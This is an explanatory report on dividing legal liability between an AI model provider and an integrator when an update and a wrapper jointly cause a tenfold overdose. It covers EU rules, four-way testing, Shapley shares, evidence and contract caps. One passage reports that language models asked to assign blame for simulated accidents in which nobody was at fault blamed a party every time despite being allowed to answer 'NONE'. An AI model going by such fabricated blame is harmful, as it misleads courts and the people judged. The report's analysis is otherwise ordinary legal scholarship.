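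### National laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new rules. They cannot make the rules stricter or weaker except where the directive allows it, so a patient in Austria should have much the same basic claim as one in Germany. Recourse, compensation for pain and claims based on fault will still differ between countries.

Germany's Bundestag first debated the government's bill on 4 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), and a committee heard expert opinions on 13 April. BVMed (2026), the German association of medical technology companies, expected parliament to finish by the end of May. The final act may differ from the bill, for example by adopting the Bundesrat's proposal about control.

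If a country adopts its law late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. But a patient generally cannot rely on a directive itself against a private company, so the delay could leave a gap in patients' protection.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for harm that the product rules leave out. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. According to Wagner, the directive would have given people suing under national fault laws access to evidence, and would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases. Wagner thinks the Commission was right to drop it.

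The European Parliament remains divided over AI liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law in a debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wanted a law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

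Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, but the Act gives injured people no claim to damages. The withdrawn law would have added little for the dosing patient, because the new product rules already provide access to evidence and helpful presumptions. It could have made more difference to a job applicant unfairly rejected by a modified recruitment tool after an update, who must rely on national law to prove which company was at fault.

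## How can a failure be traced when both changes played a part?

When two companies share the cost of an injury, a court must decide how much each contributed. The German bill, for instance, divides the cost largely according to which side mainly caused the harm. That is fairly easy to judge if a single change broke the product. If the failure came from the two changes interacting, the answer depends on which versions of the product an investigator compares.

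### Testing the model with and without the modification

Hacker and Holweg propose running the same tests on the unmodified base model and on the modified one. If the base model does not produce the harmful output, "at least not with statistical significance", the modification must be the cause and only the integrator is liable. If the base model produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original provider is liable. If both the base model and the modification contribute, for example because the integrator made an existing fault worse, the provider and the integrator may be jointly and severally liable.

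Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model works well when a failure has one cause. In one hypothetical case, a fine-tuned model falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because the integrator's training data contained several news reports of similar accusations at the same organisation. The base model makes no such accusation, so the fault lies in the fine-tuning.

With the dosing assistant, the same comparison points to the integrator. The new version of the model writes ".5 mg", which is the right amount, and the error appears only when the wrapper reads it. But the integrator can just as easily keep the wrapper and change the model. The old version then leads to the right dose and the new one to a dose ten times too high, so by this comparison the update is the cause.

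Both comparisons are accurate, and each company would naturally present the one that clears it. Each company has tested only two of the four possible combinations of model and wrapper.

### The four-way test

An investigator can instead send the same prescriptions through all four combinations and count the wrong doses that reach the carer's screen. "Without the wrapper" means that the carer sees the model's own reply. The figures below are invented and show wrong doses per 1,000 uses. Most uses still go well because, in this example, the new version drops the zero only some of the time and most prescriptions are for 1 mg or more.

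| | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Old version of the model | 2 | 4 |
| New version of the model | 3 | 30 |

The old version without the wrapper already gets 2 doses wrong, so the two changes together account for the other 28 of the 30 failures:

- The wrapper alone adds 4 − 2 = 2.
- The update alone adds 3 − 2 = 1.
- The remaining 28 − 2 − 1 = 25 occur only when the wrapper meets the new version.

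Statisticians call this design a factorial experiment and the 25 an interaction. The investigator has to keep everything else the same, including the instructions and settings, and use prescriptions that resemble the real ones. The interaction would disappear from the results if every test prescription were for 5 mg, and it would look much larger if they all came from a children's ward, where small doses are common.

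The test becomes harder to carry out as more companies contribute to a system. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the example of one company that supplies training data, a second that trains the base model, a third that fine-tunes it and a fourth that puts it to use, and notes that each one's share is difficult to prove. Testing every combination of the four contributions would take 16 sets of runs, and some combinations could not exist because a model cannot be trained without data.

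### Each change caused the failure

Courts usually begin with the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Without the update, there would have been 4 failures instead of 30, so the update accounts for 26. Without the wrapper, there would have been 3, so the wrapper accounts for 27. The total is 53, almost twice the 28 failures that the two changes added, because failures that needed both changes are counted against both companies.

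The result is much the same for one injured patient. If the failures that happen with the old version would also happen with the new one, there is an 87% chance (26 in 30) that the patient would have escaped harm without the update and, by the same reasoning, a 90% chance without the wrapper. Each change was therefore probably a cause of the injury.

In this test, "without" can mean that the defendant did not carry out the activity at all, or that the defendant carried it out carefully. Lando and Schweizer (2021) distinguish these two versions in *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* and report that scholars nearly all agree that courts use the second. In an American example they cite, a driver doing 57 miles an hour in a 50 zone hits a pedestrian. The driver is liable for speeding only if driving at 50 would have avoided the accident or made the injury less serious.

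The four-way test compares the wrapper with no wrapper, so it measures the first version. In a negligence claim, the investigator should also test the wrapper that a careful integrator would have written, such as one that can read ".5 mg". A careful provider might have given customers notice of the new format, but testing the model can't measure the effect of a notice. A court would have to decide whether the integrator would have read it and acted on it.

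The "but for" test has the opposite problem when either change alone would have caused the failures. Suppose failures rose from 2 to 30 with the modification alone, with the update alone, or with both. Each company could truthfully say that its change made no difference. Courts have often refused to let both defendants escape liability this way. Lando and Schweizer describe *Sanders v. American Body Armor*, in which a victim died of two bullet wounds, either of which would have been fatal. The family won against the maker of a defective protective vest, even though the vest could not have prevented one of the wounds.

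### Dividing the interaction

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a joint result among its contributors. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join, and with two changes there are only two orders.

| Order | Added by the wrapper | Added by the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper first, then update | 4 − 2 = 2 | 30 − 4 = 26 |
| Update first, then wrapper | 30 − 3 = 27 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
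| Average | 14.5 | 13.5 |

The averages add up to 28. Each company is responsible for the failures its change would have caused alone, plus half of the 25 that needed both changes. If the patient's loss is €100,000, the integrator would bear about €52,000 and the provider about €48,000.

This calculation leaves out the 2 failures in 30 that would have happened anyway. If a court charged them to the provider because it also made the old version, the provider's share would rise slightly, to 15.5 out of 30, making it the party that pays more.

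Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that this method suits the law because of three properties. The shares add up to the victim's whole loss. Two parties that contribute equally pay equally. If the facts change but a party's contribution does not fall, its payment does not fall either. They cite a proof by H. Peyton Young that no other method of division has all three.

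Ferey and Dehez find that dividing liability for successive injuries by the actual order of events isn't necessarily fair, because the later harm would not have happened without the earlier act. That approach might seem simpler here, where the wrapper came first and the update second, and it would make the provider bear 26 of the 28.

### Who was careless

The most serious objection to splitting the interaction equally is that it ignores how the companies behaved. Suppose the provider had warned every customer two months earlier that the new version sometimes drops the zero, and the integrator had ignored the warning. The Shapley shares would not change, because the failure rates would be the same.

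Ferey and Dehez accept this point and allow a judge to give the parties different weights. In their account, the facts about cause only set limits on each party's share. No party should pay for less than the harm it would have done alone, or for more than the harm it added to what the other would have done alone. In the example, the integrator must bear between 2 and 27 of the 28 failures and the provider between 1 and 26. Within those limits, the court divides the harm from the interaction according to fault.

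The English case *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001) shows how a court can divide liability when two parties' negligence contributed to a loss. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. Doctors then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated above the knee. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 to the fall alone and £112,008 to the amputation. It held the bank responsible for all of the first sum and 25% of the second, and the trust for the other 75%, so the bank bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006.

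A court could treat the dosing assistant in the same way. If it considered the integrator 70% to blame for the interaction and the provider 30%, the integrator would bear 2 + 17.5 = 19.5 of the 28 failures and the provider 1 + 7.5 = 8.5. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recommends similar steps for dividing liability. The court first separates the parts of the harm that have different causes, then assigns percentages of responsibility for each part.

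Ferey and Dehez argue that this procedure is the legal equivalent of a weighted Shapley value, but they also show that any division within the limits corresponds to some set of weights. A judge can therefore use the theory to reject a division outside the limits, which charges a company too much or too little, but not to determine whether 70% was the right figure.

The result also depends on how an investigator counts the changes. The overdose needed the new version and the wrapper, but it arguably also needed the integrator's instruction to state doses in milligrams. If the instruction counted as a separate change, each of the three would be assigned a third of the interaction, and the integrator, responsible for two of them, would bear two-thirds. Counting by company instead of by change avoids this, but a dispute about what counts as one change could still greatly affect how much each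 company pays.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, criticise the Shapley value for being "blind to duty". They study accidents involving several AI agents that give each other instructions, and their method checks whether an agent's action caused the harm and whether the agent broke a rule it was supposed to follow. On one set of failures, their method's average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the Shapley value. This comparison favours their method because they defined the correct answers using the same theory of responsibility. The Shapley value also did better with the weakest of the three models they tested.

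When Du and Chen kept the causes of an accident the same and changed only the rules that the agents were supposed to follow, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. So a test of the dosing assistant can't replace a decision about what each company should have done. Du and Chen's score can't be used to divide the bill either. It runs from 0 to 1, and a change scores 1 if removing it alone would have prevented the harm, so the wrapper and the update would both score 1.

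Economists also ask whether a method encourages companies to be careful. In Lando and Schweizer's model, injurers take the right precautions if careful ones pay nothing and careless ones together cover the victim's whole loss. Shapley shares can meet both conditions. In the model, however, the injurers act at the same time, whereas a provider updates an AI model that integrators have already built on. Ferey and Dehez, by contrast, expect some conflict between dividing damages fairly and dividing them in the way that prevents the most accidents.

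### How many runs the test needs

The rates in the four-way table are easy to invent but can be expensive to measure. If a combination fails 2 times in 1,000, a test of 100 prescriptions will usually find nothing. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the approximate number of runs needed for each combination:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The constant 7.85 reflects two common choices, a 5% significance level (the chance of reporting a difference when there is none) and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size). For rates of 0.002 and 0.004, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.00598 ÷ 0.000004, or about 11,700.

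| What the investigator wants to show | Failures per 1,000 | Runs of each combination |
|---|---|---|
| The update alone makes things worse | 2 and 3 | About 39,100 |
| The wrapper alone makes things worse | 2 and 4 | About 11,700 |
| The two changes together make things worse | 2 and 30 | About 310 |
| The changes do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects | All four rates | About 480 |

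The formula is less accurate when it predicts very few failures, so a cautious investigator would do somewhat more than 310 runs. Still, fewer than 2,000 runs in total would be enough to reveal the interaction. Measuring the effect of each company's change alone takes far longer, even though those effects account for only 3 of the 28 failures.

These numbers show a weakness in Hacker and Holweg's test, which depends on statistical significance. Suppose the provider runs the new base model 300 times, and the model's true failure rate is 3 in 1,000. There is about a 41% chance that the provider will see no failures, and it would then seem to have no part in the harm. With enough runs, the same model's failures would become statistically significant, and the provider could be liable under the test even though its model rarely fails. A court therefore needs to know how many runs each company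 did and how large the effect was.

The dosing assistant is also unusually easy to check, because each prescription has one right dose and software can check thousands of answers against the right doses. If a product gives advice or screens job applicants, people may have to judge each answer, which could make 11,700 runs of each combination impractical.

### Reconstructing a single failure

A good log can make much of this testing unnecessary. If the integrator has saved both the model's reply (".5 mg") and the number on the carer's screen (5), an engineer can see how the error happened. The investigator would then need the four-way test only to find out how often the error happens and what each change does alone.

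Without such a record, the investigator can try to repeat the failure. Du and Chen explain that an exact repeat requires the same model weights, the same random settings and a computer that processes one request at a time, because handling several together can slightly alter the calculations. A hosted model usually meets none of these conditions, so the investigator can only send the request many times and estimate how often the failure recurs.

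Asking another AI model to read the logs and decide who is to blame is unreliable. Du and Chen gave language models records of 300 simulated accidents in which nobody was at fault. The models blamed someone every time, even though they were told they could answer "NONE".

Ordinary logs are also weak evidence because a company can edit or delete its own. In Du and Chen's system, whoever writes a message signs it with a digital key, and the system seals the messages into a record that all parties can check. When the researchers forged entries, the system rejected them and its findings did not change. This protection fails if someone steals a key, and the record misses anything that happens outside the system. In the dosing case, the provider would also have to agree to sign its model's replies.

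*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that without a record of where each part of a system came from and what it did (its provenance), an investigator can still list the companies involved but cannot divide responsibility according to what each one caused.

### When the old version has gone

Half of the four-way test requires the old version of the model. The provider may have shut that version down before anyone is hurt, and an integrator that rented access has no copy of it.

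Some providers keep the old weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research and the possible welfare of the models, but it does not mention evidence for legal disputes. It also does not promise customers access to the old models. It says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number, and it was only exploring whether to keep some available after retirement. The weights alone might not reproduce an old service exactly, since the provider may also have changed the filters and software around the model.

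Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where providers would deposit reference copies of their base models. Storage would not be a serious obstacle, since a model takes up gigabytes or terabytes. If a provider deposited no copy, a court would presume that its model was at fault until the provider showed otherwise, which it could do by giving evidence confidentially to a neutral expert. This presumption would need new legislation. To trace an interaction failure, the repository would have to hold every version, because a copy of the new model alone would fill only half of the table.

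To protect itself, the integrator can send the old version a fixed set of test prescriptions while it is still running and save the raw replies. The wrapper acts only after the model has answered, so the integrator can later pass the saved replies through any wrapper and fill in both results for the old version. This doesn't work for fine-tuning or new instructions. They change what the model writes, so the integrator would need separate replies from the model with and without the modification.

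### Who holds the evidence

Each company holds part of what an investigator would need.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the model's raw reply | The integrator, if it saves them, and the provider, often for a limited time | Whether the model wrote "0.5 mg" or ".5 mg" |
| The wrapper's code on the day of the injury | The integrator | How 0.5 became 5 |
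| The date the provider switched versions | The provider | Which version answered the carer |
| The old model | The provider | What would have happened without the update |
| The figure on the screen | The integrator or the home-care agency | What the carer relied on |

A court can order companies to disclose evidence only if it still exists. The law firm Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* reports that logs of AI use are often stored on another company's platform that deletes them after a short time by default. In the United States, a company has to preserve relevant records once it knows, or should know, that a claim is likely. Kilpatrick reports that no court has set a special standard for AI records. The home-care agency might not learn for weeks that an overdose came from the software, and by then the provider may have deleted its copy of the reply.

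Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a court to act if a company loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them. *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026), a post on the legal blog Subject to Inquiry, explains that if the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it. Courts do not appear to have settled what steps are reasonable for AI systems.

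In the best-known dispute over AI logs, a copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of logs with users' identities removed, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable* (2026). An earlier order had required OpenAI to keep preserving logs. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* reports that the court ended this duty as of September 26, 2025, and excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK for privacy reasons. The publishers have also asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

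Privacy could be an even greater obstacle in the dosing case, because the logs contain patients' prescriptions. The integrator can reduce the problem by removing names and keeping only the prescription, the model's reply, the displayed dose and the model's version.

Missing evidence can also determine how much a company owes the patient. As Lando and Schweizer read the American Law Institute's rules, the injured person must prove that a company's negligence caused some part of the harm. The company then has to provide evidence for dividing the loss. If neither the company nor the court can find such evidence, the law treats the company as the cause of the whole loss. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.*, two companies had polluted a lake and killed the owner's fish. The court could not separate the damage and held both companies jointly liable. A provider that had discarded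 the old model, or an integrator that had kept no logs, could likewise be held liable for the whole loss.

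## What do contracts and update notices settle between the companies?

A court may decide that the integrator is 70% responsible for an injury and the provider 30%, but the contract between them can move most of the loss to one company. The provider's policies also determine how much warning an integrator gets before an update, and so its chance of preventing an injury. Small integrators usually buy access on the provider's standard terms and have little power to change them.

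### How much warning integrators get

Providers usually publish their rules for retiring models separately from their contracts. The table compares the notice periods in the OpenAI policy described earlier with those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* and the documentation of DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts other firms' models.

| Company | Notice before it retires a model | Date of the policy |
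|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | December 3, 2026 |
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, as little as two weeks for previews | Late 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Usually a retirement date published when a stable version comes out | August 2025 |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days, though it may follow the original provider's schedule for models such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's | March 2026 |

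In 2025, Anthropic gave 189 days' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 3, but every retirement date it has set since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days after the announcement. On November 23, for example, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. Anthropic also lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model. The date for Claude Fable 5.2 is November 9, 2027, so an integrator that starts using that model now can plan on about eleven months of use.

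Providers can also postpone a model's retirement, which gives customers more time. On September 14, 2026, Google extended the life of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image by more than five months, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

A notice is useful only if the integrator sees it. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its Claude API, but tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set different dates for the same models. On OpenAI's developer forum, one thread active in November 2026 was about a shutdown that OpenAI had announced by email but not on its deprecations page. In another, from October 30, a poster complained that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027 "without required notice". If OpenAI had announced that date only in late October, customers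 would have had about 11 weeks' notice instead of six months.

A published notice period may not be a contractual promise. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 23, 2026, list several documents as part of the contract, but not the deprecations page. They also let Anthropic end the whole contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, half the period it publishes for retiring one model. An integrator that received only 30 days' notice of a retirement could therefore find it hard to claim damages.

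OpenAI's customers may have a better argument. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the retirement policy counts as documentation, breaking it could breach the contract. OpenAI also promises to email customers if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. A customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, with 30 days' written notice. This doesn't let the customer keep the old version, and a change in how the model writes decimals would probably not count as a material reduction.

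### What an integrator can do with the time

Notice helps most when the provider describes the change, keeps both versions running for a while, and lets the integrator stay on the old version until its product is ready. If the provider had noted in a changelog that the new model sometimes writes ".5" instead of "0.5", the dosing assistant's developers could have checked the wrapper's search pattern first.

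Without that warning, they could still have found the error by testing. In the invented figures used to trace the failure, the assistant showed 30 wrong doses per 1,000 uses after the update. At that rate, a test of 100 typical prescriptions has about a 95% chance of producing at least one wrong dose. Sixty days is ample time to run the test and repair the wrapper, but probably not enough if the integrator also needs a medical device regulator's permission to change the model.

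Once the provider retires the old version, companies can no longer stay on it. This matters more for a product that needs months of clinical testing than for a wrapper that needs one corrected line.

When Anthropic retires a model, requests for it fail with an error. For a dosing assistant, this is safer than sending the requests to a newer model, which could show a wrong dose that a carer then gives. A carer who sees no dose will probably ask someone. The integrator still has to make sure its own software does not hide the error.

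An integrator gives up most of these protections if it uses a model name that the provider regularly points to a newer model. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI replaced the model behind the name chat-latest and said it would keep doing so regularly, according to its *Changelog*. It recommended its GPT-6.2 models for finished products instead.

Testing may also become less convenient. A notice on OpenAI's forum gave November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for Evals, the company's tool for testing models. Integrators that relied on it would have to move their tests elsewhere.

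### Fine-tuned models

A retirement notice is less useful to an integrator whose fine-tuning disappears with the base model, as it does at OpenAI. In a May 2026 forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer who had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the shutdown meant they "would have wasted money and compute". In another, *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, a developer asked what would happen to models fine-tuned from GPT-4o, since OpenAI offered no fine-tuning on GPT-5.

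In June 2025, Microsoft's *Model retirements* gave fine-tuned models on Azure a separate retirement schedule from their base models. Google Cloud began offering fine-tuning on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026, but only as a preview. An integrator on Google Cloud can repeat its training on a newer base model but still has to retest the result.

### Who bears the loss under standard terms

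Providers' standard contracts limit what a customer can recover. Anthropic supplies its service "as is", does not promise that the model's answers are accurate, and makes the customer responsible for checking whether they suit its purpose. Neither Anthropic nor the customer owes the other more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months, or anything for indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar cap. Google also limits claims over its Gemini API to 12 months' payments, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

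The contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost of claims that somebody else brings. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer indemnifies OpenAI against claims related to the customer's own applications, and the cap does not apply to indemnities. A revised agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, and ConductAtlas recorded in July that its cap still did not apply to them.

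Suppose the dosing assistant's integrator paid the provider €6,000 last year. The patient's loss is €100,000, and a court assigns 70% of it to the integrator and 30% to the provider. The table shows who ends up bearing the loss, assuming the cap covers the two companies' claims against each other and a court enforces it.

| Who pays the patient | No cap or indemnity | Cap on both companies | Cap, plus an indemnity for the customer's application |
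|---|---|---|---|
| The integrator | Integrator €70,000, provider €30,000 | Integrator €94,000, provider €6,000 | Integrator €94,000, provider €6,000 |
| The provider | Integrator €70,000, provider €30,000 | Integrator €6,000, provider €94,000 | Integrator €100,000, provider nothing |

If the contract has only a cap, most of the loss stays with the company the patient sues. Patients would often prefer to sue the provider, which is usually larger, so the indemnity matters a lot to providers. But it is worth little if the integrator cannot pay €100,000, and US courts often require clear wording before they let an indemnity cover a company's own negligence.

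Anthropic's terms require a narrower indemnity from customers, covering claims related to the data they send and to use that breaks certain rules, such as the usage policy. A provider with such a clause might argue that the overdose claim relates to the prescription the carer typed in. The integrator would reply that the prescription was correct.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, state that the company does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness. Eleven days later, the company released versions of its models set up for clinical questions. The clause may still protect OpenAI against an integrator, but the release would make it harder to argue that nobody could have expected medical use.

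### Indemnities that lapse when the customer modifies the product

Providers also indemnify their customers, but mainly against claims that the service or its answers infringe copyrights, patents or other intellectual property. These indemnities would not cover an overdose even if the integrator had changed nothing.

Modifying the system can remove even this protection. Anthropic does not cover a claim to the extent that it arises from the customer's changes or data, or from combining the service with other companies' technology, so the indemnity should still apply if the wrapper had nothing to do with the alleged infringement. OpenAI's November 2026 terms are stricter about the model's answers. They withdraw the indemnity if the customer modified the answer or used it "in combination with products or services" from elsewhere. Read literally, that could exclude almost any answer that reaches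 a user through an integrator's own software.

An integrator can also lose OpenAI's indemnity by switching off a relevant safety filter or by fine-tuning on files it had no right to use. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* let it refuse to cover claims about the service itself if they arose from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by others. The 2025 agreement lists only modification. That could still include fine-tuning done by the customer, but it is less clear whether it includes fine-tuning that OpenAI carries out on the customer's instructions.

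### Where the law overrides the contract

None of these terms can reduce what the patient receives under the EU's new product liability rules. Those rules leave out purely financial losses, and the contract often determines who pays for them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that on October 13 JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear any losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent.

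The law restricts contracts between companies less. Under the EU directive, small software suppliers can contract out of recourse, but larger ones may not be able to. That doubt could also affect ordinary liability caps, because a cap is in effect a partial waiver of recourse. In the example above, a €6,000 cap stops the integrator from recovering €24,000 of the provider's share. In the United States, the proposed AI LEAD Act would void some waivers.

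Many courts also refuse to enforce a liability cap in cases of gross negligence, a failure of care far worse than an ordinary mistake. OpenAI's agreement includes this exception. Anthropic's doesn't, but its cap applies only as far as the law permits. Both companies send disputes with customers to private arbitration, so public rulings on their caps may be rare. The closest public test of such a cap concerns security software.

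### Delta v. CrowdStrike

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for its Falcon software. According to 2LT International News, more than eight million Windows computers crashed. Delta Air Lines, a customer, cancelled 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia that October.

CrowdStrike says that its contract with Delta limits the damages, so Delta's best chance of recovering more is to prove gross negligence. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed that claim to proceed (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had "tested the July update on one computer" (ruling quoted in AirlineGeeks, *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*). The judge found this allegation sufficient under a lenient standard and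 did not decide whether it was true.

Delta is also suing for computer trespass, alleging that CrowdStrike put an unauthorised "back door" into its systems. This claim would rarely work against the provider of a hosted model, because the provider changes software on its own computers. Delta withdrew its product liability claim before the ruling, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

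Almost all of the money at stake could depend on the contract's cap on damages. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, the ruling suggests that the contract will limit any damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects Delta either to lose or to recover no more than a few million dollars. CrowdStrike said in *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of its annual report filed on March 5, 2026, that discovery, in which each side obtains the other's evidence, was still under way. The court does not appear to have ruled on the cap since then.

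Although its contracts capped customers' claims, CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses, after insurance, for the incident and related matters over the two financial years to January 2026. Passengers, who had no such contract, sued it for negligence. A federal court dismissed their case in June 2025, and their appeal was pending when CrowdStrike filed its report.

If Delta recovers more than its contract with CrowdStrike allows, integrators will have a stronger argument against liability caps when a provider releases an update without basic testing. The dosing assistant's provider would be in a much better position than CrowdStrike, because its new model worked and gave the right amount. An accusation of gross negligence would be more plausible if the provider had moved its other customers to the new version without warning after several had reported tenfold errors.

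### Giving the risk to the company in control

Larger customers can negotiate their contracts. In September 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis advised companies to assign each risk to whoever can best understand and control it. Its *AI Deliverables and Liability* covers suppliers that use AI to produce work for a client, such as software or financial analysis. The supplier would be responsible for meeting the specification and testing properly, and the client for the data it supplies, any changes it later makes, and any use outside the agreed purpose.

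Morgan Lewis suggests writing this division into the liability clauses instead of relying on a general disclaimer. Ordinary defects would stay under the general cap, and the supplier would first have to correct the work. Separate or higher caps could apply to risks such as data protection. The supplier would not be liable if the client skipped an agreed safeguard, such as having a person review the result. The firm notes that the market has not settled on one approach. Broad disclaimers remain common for standard AI products, but customers are pushing back where AI does important work.

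The advice suits the contract between the integrator and the home-care agency. The integrator would promise that the screen shows the prescribed dose, and the agency would promise to train its carers and use the assistant only for the patients it was designed for. An agency that changed the assistant's settings to cover newborns would bear that risk.

It is harder to apply between the integrator and the provider, because each controlled one of the two changes that caused the overdose. They could instead agree on what each must do around an update. For example, the provider could give 90 days' notice, describe changes in output format and keep the old version running during that time. The integrator could test its product in the first 60 days and report any problem. If the provider switched early, it would pay for failures that testing would have caught. If the integrator did not test, the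 integrator would pay for those failures.

Without such an agreement, the integrator may have to promise the agency more than the provider has promised the integrator. The agency can demand a warranty that the displayed doses are correct, while the provider supplies the model "as is". The integrator then has to manage the extra risk through its own testing, its price or its insurance.

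## Which rule for splitting responsibility works best?

A contract can move a loss from one company to the other, but it does not bind the patient, and some laws override it. Courts and lawmakers still need a rule for who pays in the first place. Most proposals come down to one of four:

- Under the modifier rule, whoever substantially modified the system answers for all of it.
- Under the latest-change rule, whoever changed the system last answers.
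- Under the invitation rule, the original provider answers for modifications that it could foresee or that it invited.
- Under shared liability, both companies answer in full to the injured person and then divide the loss according to cause and care.

A good rule compensates the patient and gives both companies a reason to prevent the next injury. Shared liability does best on both counts, but it can be harsh on a company that did almost nothing wrong, and its results depend on how well a court can judge each company's care.

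### Who could have prevented the injury most cheaply?

American courts often judge carelessness with the Hand test, named after Judge Learned Hand. Under this test, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would probably prevent. In the invented example used earlier, the dosing assistant displays 1,000 doses a day and the update makes 26 more of them wrong. If one wrong dose in 100 causes an injury costing €100,000, the expected loss is 26 × 0.01 × €100,000, or €26,000 a day. Testing the update for €1,000 would clearly have been worthwhile.

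The Hand test requires a court to estimate these figures. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed the easier task of deciding only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. That party, often called the cheapest cost avoider, pays even if it was not careless. It then has a reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost, and the court does not have to work out which ones those are.

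When a provider updates a hosted model, the cheapest cost avoider can change within days.

| Stage | Who can prevent the overdose most cheaply | How |
|---|---|---|
| Before the provider announces the new version | Provider | Only the provider knows about the change, and it can compare the old and new replies and describe the differences |
| While both versions are running | Integrator | It can put sample prescriptions through the whole product, including the wrapper, which the provider cannot see |
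| Just after the switch, as complaints arrive | Provider | It hears from many customers and can return all of them to the old version at once |
| After the old version has gone | Integrator | It can correct the wrapper or make it reject doses above a safe limit |

If the integrator runs downloaded weights, it is usually the cheapest cost avoider, because nothing changes until it installs a new version.

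A company's duty can grow when it receives complaints. In 2013, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that once Google knew its search engine was automatically suggesting defamatory phrases, it had to take reasonable steps against them. Hacker and Holweg argue that the same principle applies to providers of language models and to the companies that adapt them.

It is difficult to name a single cheapest cost avoider when both companies could have helped prevent the failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law, warns that a party with nothing to lose will spend too little on prevention. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that no company in the supply chain fully understands how the whole system works. Both points count against any rule that makes only one company pay.

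### Should the company that modified the model pay for everything?

The modifier rule is simple for the patient, who has one company to sue. It also places responsibility on the integrator, which knows how the model is used because it chose the model for dosing and designed the product for carers.

*Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, 2026) gives a more developed argument for holding modifiers responsible. Zhang calls fine-tuning "capability reconfiguration" because it changes how a model behaves, what risks it carries and which uses it suits, whereas the law tends to treat it as ordinary use. Zhang argues that responsibility should therefore follow the ability to control the model. The proposed duty of care would cover the whole fine-tuning process, with separate liability for the training data. An objective test would decide which new capabilities were foreseeable, and companies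 would have to disclose risks and keep records.

Zhang's principle does not support making the integrator pay for every failure, though. An integrator controls its fine-tuning but not when a provider replaces a hosted base model. If responsibility follows control, the provider should answer for failures caused by the replacement.

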